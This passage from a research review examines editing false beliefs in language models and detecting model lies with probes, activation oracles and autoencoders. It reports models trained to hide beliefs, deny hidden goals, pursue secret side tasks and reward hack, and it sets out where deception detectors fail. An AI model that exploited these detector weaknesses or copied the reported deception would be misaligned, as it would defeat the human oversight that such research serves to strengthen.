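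Direct edits to the weights carry over less well. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee et al., 2026) edited facts in Llama-3.1-8B in English, then checked whether the new answer had become more probable than the old one. With the AlphaEdit method, on one of the paper's two datasets, the new answer was more probable for 97% of facts in English and 90% in German, but only 54–59% in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. Even these lower figures may overstate how well the edits carried over, because if the model never knew the original fact in Urdu, for example, the new answer could come out ahead by chance.

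Methods of this kind treat part of the network as a lookup table. The subject of a sentence produces an internal state k, called a key, and the weights return a value that leads to the answer. An edit changes the value for the English key, k₁, by an amount r. The same subject in Hindi produces a different key, k₂. With the simplest method, the change that reaches it is α·r, where:

α = (k₁ᵀ C⁻¹ k₂) / (k₁ᵀ C⁻¹ k₁)

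C describes how keys vary in ordinary text. If the two keys are identical, α is 1 and the whole edit transfers. In Llama, α peaked at about 0.4 for German and stayed below 0.08 for Hindi and Urdu, so less than 8% of the edit transferred to those two languages. This puts numbers on the explanation for why Rashed Al Shashai's nationality might be available only from the Arabic form of his name.

Better-aligned keys would not be enough, because the change that Hindi needs may point in another direction. If γ is the part of the needed change that lies along r, and the rest is perpendicular to it, the error relative to the size of the edit is:

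error² = (γ − α)² + (perpendicular part / size of r)²

Suppose γ is 0.5, α is 0.08 and the perpendicular part is as large as r. The squared error is then (0.5 − 0.08)² + 1, or about 1.18. Raising α to 0.5 would still leave a squared error of 1. Verma and colleagues found that the perpendicular part was the main obstacle. When they trained the model to align its languages, more of the edit carried over between them, but the answers improved only partly.

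Other tests of direct editing gave similar results. *CLM-Bench* (2026) reports that Chinese and English edits are almost independent of each other. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) reports that edits made in English to stop toxic answers mostly failed when attackers translated their requests.

These failures don't prove that the model stores each language's facts separately. Verma and colleagues point out that the layer where a method writes an edit can differ from the layer where the model stores the fact. SDF may transfer better because thousands of varied documents change the model in many places, while a direct edit attaches the new answer to one English key. The SDF experiment also used a much larger model.

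### Changes to other beliefs

An integrated model should also revise beliefs that follow from the new one. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* tested this with truth probes on two Llama 3 models. After implanting a claim, the author measured how much the probe's probability changed for the claim and for related statements that the claim should make more likely. For example, if astronomers had discovered a new dwarf planet, schools would be more likely to have updated their science lessons.

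| Implanted claim | 3B model: claim | 3B model: related | 8B model: claim | 8B model: related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | +0.53 | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| A new dwarf planet | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Mathematical results depend on location | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

The change spread more widely in the smaller model, but that model's ratings of unrelated statements also changed, so part of the spread may have been general disturbance. The larger model's ratings mostly stayed the same for unrelated statements, and for related ones except the claim about mathematics. This is less spread than Slocum and colleagues found in behavior, but their tasks depended directly on the implanted claim, whereas a new dwarf planet makes a change in school lessons only slightly more likely.

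Training on false claims also weakened the model's general distinction between true and false statements. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap between the probe's average ratings of plainly true and plainly false statements fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Fitting a new probe didn't restore the gap. Training on ordinary conversations left it unchanged, but training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so the false claims may not be the only cause.

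Sutradhar and Roger found a more specific kind of damage by asking models whether various things were real or fictional. Before training, Qwen3-8B gave invented things, such as the "Ondari River", a 0.8% probability of being real. The average was 34% after SDF on a single false claim and 12% in the prompt-conditioned model. Real things kept their high ratings, so SDF had made the model more likely to accept unfamiliar things as real.

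The most worrying side effect appeared only when a model received more training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used SDF to teach Llama 3.3 70B that reward hacking is acceptable. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task, such as by making a program exit before anyone can test it. Learning to reward hack can cause emergent misalignment, but a training prompt that describes the hacking as acceptable can prevent that misalignment. Jose and Stastny hoped an implanted belief would protect the model in the same way.

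The belief passed tests adapted from those of Slocum and colleagues, including debates and requests for self-criticism. The researchers then trained the model to reward hack on coding problems. It became more misaligned than models without the implanted belief, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. The prompt still prevented most of the harm. In another experiment, they used SDF to link reward hacking with particular ethical views, and the model adopted those views once it learned to hack. They conclude that SDF can create a new association but does not easily override an old one.

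Whether reward hacking is acceptable is a question of values, so the result may not apply to facts about cakes or golfers. Still, the old link between hacking and bad character seems to have survived even though the model's answers contradicted it in every test, and the link affected what the model learned next.

### Checking a correction

Correcting a model's error has one advantage over implanting a falsehood, which is that the truth usually agrees with the rest of what the model has learned. The connections to other facts that undermined the inverse cube law should therefore support a correction. This helps less with isolated facts, such as a person's birthplace, where the old answer contradicts little else.

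Asking directly about the corrected fact is the weakest check, because a model that is only following its prompt can pass it. A developer should also ask the model whether the old answer is right, since models can accept an answer they no longer give. The developer should also have the model look for errors in a text that asserts the correction. If the old belief survives, it may show up in the errors the model reports, as the true law of gravity did. Tasks that depend on the fact without mentioning it can show whether the model uses the correction.

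The developer needs to repeat all of these checks in languages with other scripts, and without any system prompt or tag that was present in training. The checks should also cover other personas, which the three measures of belief depth leave out. To detect side effects, the developer needs to compare the model's ratings of unrelated true, false and invented statements before and after the edit. An old association can affect what a model learns later, so a correction that passes every test needs testing again after the next round of training.

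## What lie detectors and belief readers assume

A developer who has corrected a false belief, or who suspects a model of hiding something, would like to check what the model believes without taking its word for it. The argument for using lie detectors and belief readers to do this has four premises:

1. The model has stored the fact.
2. The fact is active when the model speaks, so the activations contain it.
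3. The fact appears there in the same form in every context, so a detector built in one context works in the others.
4. The fact is what guides the model's behavior.

Each premise can fail on its own. The models that Calderon and colleagues tested had stored many facts that they could not recall without reasoning first. In Mallen and colleagues' quirky models, probes could read the correct answer while the model answered as Bob, but nobody showed that the model used that answer. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports a similar difference between what detects deception in a model and what controls the deception.

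The two pictures disagree most directly on the premise about form. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare lie detection to interrogation, which works to some extent because people are often stressed when they lie. A model may have no such common sign of lying. A chess program can often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to let another attack, without any internal state that represents them. It finds each one by searching for good moves. Similarly, a model could lie in many contexts without any internal state common to all of them.

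The main methods rely on different premises:

| Method | Stored | Active | Same form | Guides behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth probe | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed only to predict behavior |
| Deception probe, which looks for a sign of lying | Needed for a lie about a stored fact | The model must register that its statement is false | Needed for the sign of lying | Not needed, since a by-product of lying is enough |
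| Questioning the model | Needed | Not needed, since the question can prompt recall | Not needed, but the belief must not change between the statement and the question | The belief must determine the answer |
| Tools that turn activations into text | Not needed, since they can report what the model inferred from its context | Needed | Needed, since the tool learned from other texts | Needed only to predict behavior |

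### Whose belief makes a statement a lie?

A person lies when they assert something they believe is false. A sincere mistake is therefore not a lie, but a true statement is a lie if the speaker believes it is false.

With a language model, we also have to say which context the belief comes from. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) counts a statement as a lie only if the model knows during that conversation that the statement is false. It notes that *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for lie detectors, also counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts a belief the model holds in any other context. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compares each statement with what the Assistant says by default, even when the model is playing a persona who disagrees. These rules should usually agree if models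 are integrated, but they can label the same reply differently if models are context-bound.

Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different model, and then had great difficulty getting it to drop that identity. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" contradicts what Gemini says elsewhere but isn't a lie. The evidence is only behavioral, and identity may be an unusually easy belief to change, since a system prompt is normally a good guide to which assistant a model is supposed to be.

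Suppose an online shop uses a chat model as a salesperson called Mara. In a neutral conversation, the model says that a herbal tea has no effect on blood pressure. As Mara, after many turns praising the tea, it tells a customer that the tea lowers blood pressure. Later, to sell the customer some expensive capsules, it says that the tea has no effect. A lie detector compares each of these claims with the model's answer in the neutral conversation.

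| Mara's claim | If the model is integrated | If Mara's belief has changed | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tea lowers blood pressure | A lie | A sincere mistake | Alarm |
| The tea has no effect | Honest | A lie that happens to be true | No alarm |

If the model is integrated, the detector is right both times. If Mara's belief has changed, the detector raises a false alarm and then misses a lie. A detector that tracked Mara's current belief would avoid both errors, but it would not flag a false health claim made to a customer. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore measure against the Assistant's default belief, since users see the same false statement whatever the model's internal reason for making it.

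### Instructed lies and trained lies

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) built a deception probe that later studies often use for comparison. They gave a model simple true facts, after instructing it either to be honest or to be dishonest, and trained a linear probe to tell the two sets of activations apart. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe and found an apparent error in how the released code set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the figure for role-play scenarios from 96% to 73.2%.

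*Liars' Bench* sorts lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about. In one setting, the prompt tells the model to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In others, the model denies knowing the user's gender, gives a wrong answer to someone who seems to be building a weapon, or denies having dangerous knowledge. Existing detectors performed close to chance in many settings. The benchmark inspired the leaderboard for a July 2026 competition in which, according to EleutherAI, 19 teams tried to build better detectors.

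Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested whether the activations lacked a signal of deception or the probes used the wrong direction. They asked Mistral-Small-3.1-24B whether its last response had been deceptive, supplied the answer "No", and read the activations at that answer. Probes trained on other kinds of lie averaged an AUROC of 0.41 across the four settings above. On denials of dangerous knowledge, nearly all of these probes scored between 0.12 and 0.19, so they usually ranked lies as more honest than truthful replies. Probes trained on half of each setting's own examples and tested on the other half averaged 0.93. The activations therefore usually contain something that separates lies from honest replies, although a probe trained within one setting may learn features unrelated to lying.

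A model trained to lie may have learned only to give false answers without believing otherwise, so Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models that state the hidden belief in their reasoning but deny it in their answers. Some hide the user's gender, as Cywiński and colleagues' model does. One of these, which believed the user was female, used feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, so the belief also affected a task that didn't mention gender.

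The team compared detectors on these models and on ordinary models prompted to lie about trivia. One detector was Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe. Another uses the model's activations at its answer to the question "Did you lie?" A third, from *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), uses a fixed list of follow-up questions, such as whether it is ever wrong to lie, and detects lies from the pattern in the model's probabilities of answering yes or no. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged as lies, so 0.5 is chance.

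| Detector | Balanced accuracy: prompted lies | Balanced accuracy: trained lies | AUROC: prompted lies | AUROC: trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Fixed follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A separate model that read the reasoning did better on the trained lies, scoring 0.82. The comparison favored this model because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

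Lies that a model was not instructed to tell may be even harder to detect. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), detectors with overall AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 separated instructed deception from truthful replies almost perfectly but barely distinguished spontaneous deception.

### Is the belief shifting, or is the detector poor?

Some of these failures come from the labels. Cooney and colleagues had a model check the answer key for the weapons questions in *Liars' Bench*. The model disagreed with the official answer in 34% of the samples labeled as lies and 13% of those labeled as honest. If the official answer is wrong, a model that contradicts it may be telling the truth. In an earlier version of the same test, Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B often picked a wrong letter and then told the user it had done so deliberately, which is closer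 to a refusal than a lie.

The threshold also explains part of the poor result on the trained lies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.75, so it still ranked lies somewhat above honest replies, but its balanced accuracy was 0.52 because the cutoff chosen on ordinary replies was in the wrong place. The same probe also did badly when the model was prompted, rather than trained, to keep the user's gender secret, so it seems not to detect this kind of lie at all. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, so its drop on the trained lies probably comes from the training.

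Von Klinski and colleagues give the clearest evidence about training data. They gave models 15 personas who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected each persona's false answers along with the Assistant's true ones. In the first test, each answer stayed with the prompt that produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. In the second, both answers followed the persona's prompt. The third tested whether probes confuse truth with following instructions. The user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe should rank "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, above "[11]", which is wrong but in the right format. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

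| Probe | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The new probe is an ordinary linear probe trained on elementary facts. Its training data included questions where the prompt demanded the wrong answer, which separated truth from obedience to the prompt. On the persona tests, it scored at least 0.900 in all three models. This is good evidence for the integrated picture, because one direction tracked the Assistant's view of the facts even while the prompt called for a persona who rejects them. Some of the success may come from wording, since the Assistant's answers appeal to evidence and expert consensus and a conspiracy theorist's do not. The personas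 also came from short prompts and single questions, not from long conversations like those that reversed Lampinen and colleagues' probes.

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to report whether they had just lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in training, but reached only 0.70–0.75 on other kinds. The paper considers three explanations for this weak generalization, which the experiment can't distinguish. The first is that beliefs shift with context. A model playing a public relations officer may sincerely hold different beliefs about a product recall, in which case the detector learns to spot a change of context. The second is that the model may be unable to tell why it gave its answer, and the third is that some of the labeled lies may be reflexes.

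Shifting beliefs are the better explanation only when a detector still fails after researchers have corrected its labels, threshold and training data. The reversed readings in long conversations come closest to meeting that condition, though they may also have another cause.

The best recent results suggest that weak probes caused many of the earlier failures. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on 163,016 transcripts, most of which show in the text itself whether the reply is false. Their most powerful probe is a small transformer that reads six layers and every token of the final exchange. They tested it on two models that both denied having a hidden goal that only one of them had. Although the transcripts had the same structure, the probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the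 honest denials. However, training may also have made the goal more familiar to the model that had it, and the probe could have used that familiarity as a cue.

*Rift* (2026) reports further evidence that the deception signal takes a common form. A deception detector built on Qwen also worked on two other model families once each activation was converted into its similarities to 48 shared reference examples. The signal also carried over between languages.

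### Turning activations into text

A probe tests for one thing that its designer chose in advance. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer any question about another model's activations. Researchers insert the activations into the oracle's input and ask, for example, whether the other model believes it is being evaluated or is in real use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks this with the two options in both orders, in case the oracle tends to pick whichever comes last.

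*Activation Oracles* (2025) trained each oracle on about a million examples from an ordinary chat model, then used it on fine-tuned versions of that model without further training. This assumes that fine-tuning leaves the form of the activations largely unchanged. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists other problems, including vague and invented answers. An oracle may also reconstruct the text from the activations and answer from that. It would then be guessing what a reader of the conversation would believe, which doesn't help when a model's belief differs from what its transcript suggests.

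Natural language autoencoders use the reconstruction of activations as a check. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation h in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training makes this quantity as small as possible on average:

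error = ‖h − rebuilt h‖²

Anthropic explains that nobody can check the descriptions directly because nobody knows what an activation really encodes. The trained systems recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations, but a description can help rebuild an activation and still be partly false. For example, when a text mentioned a dynasty, the description might name a king who wasn't in the text.

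Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Some descriptions indicated that the model thought it was being tested when it hadn't said so. These were more common on test transcripts than on real conversations, and became rarer when the tests were rewritten to be more realistic. This supports the descriptions only indirectly, because the model's actual belief can't be observed. The researchers also checked whether the described states affect behavior. At the end of the first line of a rhyme, the description included a plan to end on "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted the change into a steering direction and applied it to the model, which worked about half the time.

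A model's belief about whether it is being tested concerns the current conversation, so it can differ in another one. A tool can read such beliefs whether the model has one world model or many, as long as the activations express them in the same way across contexts, so that the tool can still interpret them.

### A signal for the contexts that matter

One reply to these difficulties is that oversight doesn't need a universal way to read beliefs. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that detectors will be one useful auditing tool among several, from a strong hope, that they will support claims such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a certain goal". A detector that responds to general misbehavior rather than to lying specifically can still meet the weak hope, as long as it helps catch the harmful cases.

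Results with AI agents support the weak hope. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on agents that had a secret task in addition to the user's. The probes detected steps toward the secret task with AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two benchmarks, slightly better than language models that read the agents' actions and cost far more to run. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe detected false reports by Gemini agents with an AUROC of 0.979. It used the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed the agents' transcripts, so it can't have been reading Gemini's beliefs.

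A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many lies. The same probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts at a false alarm rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. When lies are rare, even a low false alarm rate can also make most alarms wrong. If one denial in 100 were a lie, a detector that caught 94% of lies and flagged 3% of honest denials would flag an average of 0.94 lies and 2.97 honest denials per 100, so only about 24% of its alarms would be right.

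The reply also holds only if developers can test detectors in the contexts that matter. Smith and colleagues argue that developers can't yet do this for the most serious case, a capable model that strategically deceives people to pursue its own goals, because researchers have no examples of it that they can label with confidence.

### Four remedies and their costs

**Training on many contexts.** Training on more varied data has had mixed results. Hopkins and colleagues found that combining datasets didn't improve detection of new kinds of lie, and when Cooney and colleagues tried more varied training data for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe, its median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests on agents, however, more data did help. Whether the data separate deception from features that often accompany it may matter more than how varied they are.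 Many of Hollinsworth and colleagues' transcripts pair honest and deceptive first replies with honest and deceptive answers to a follow-up question, so the word "Yes" doesn't reveal the label. This approach requires a large labeled dataset, and researchers can only break misleading associations they have thought of. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for such associations almost perfectly, yet scored 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same persona prompt.

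Hollinsworth and colleagues recalibrate within a conversation by supplying both "Yes" and "No" as answers to a follow-up question and subtracting one score from the other, much as Lampinen and colleagues did to get their margin. This removes any shift that affects both answers equally, but it takes an extra reading each time and can't correct a reversal. A developer could look for reversals by inserting questions with known answers, but these would have to cover the disputed subject, because Gemma's readings for general facts stayed correct while those for chakras reversed. The developer may not know the answers on that subject, and asking the questions could itself change the model's state.

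**Asking under several personas.** The developer can put the same question to the model in different personas, such as the Assistant, a historian and an outside reviewer. Hopkins and colleagues found that models of every size recognized lies better when asked about "the AI in this conversation" than about themselves, perhaps because this let them step out of a role. The method takes only a few more queries and no access to activations. But if the answers differ, the developer still has to work out whether the model lied or its belief changed with the persona. If the answers agree, the model may be hiding the same thing in every persona. A reviewer that sees only the transcript also can't tell an honest denial from a dishonest one with the same wording.

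Researchers can combine probes with behavioral tests. A task such as the French translation can reveal a belief that the model denies, and it shows that the belief guides behavior, which a probe reading doesn't. But each belief needs its own tests, some beliefs have few consequences that are safe to test, and a capable model may notice that it is being evaluated. Cooney and colleagues also point out that checking a detector requires first establishing the belief in some other way, so researchers can test the detector only on lies that another method can already expose. The behavioral test should come as close as possible to the conversation that the probe reads, because a belief shown in a neutral conversation may be gone when the model makes the suspicious statement.
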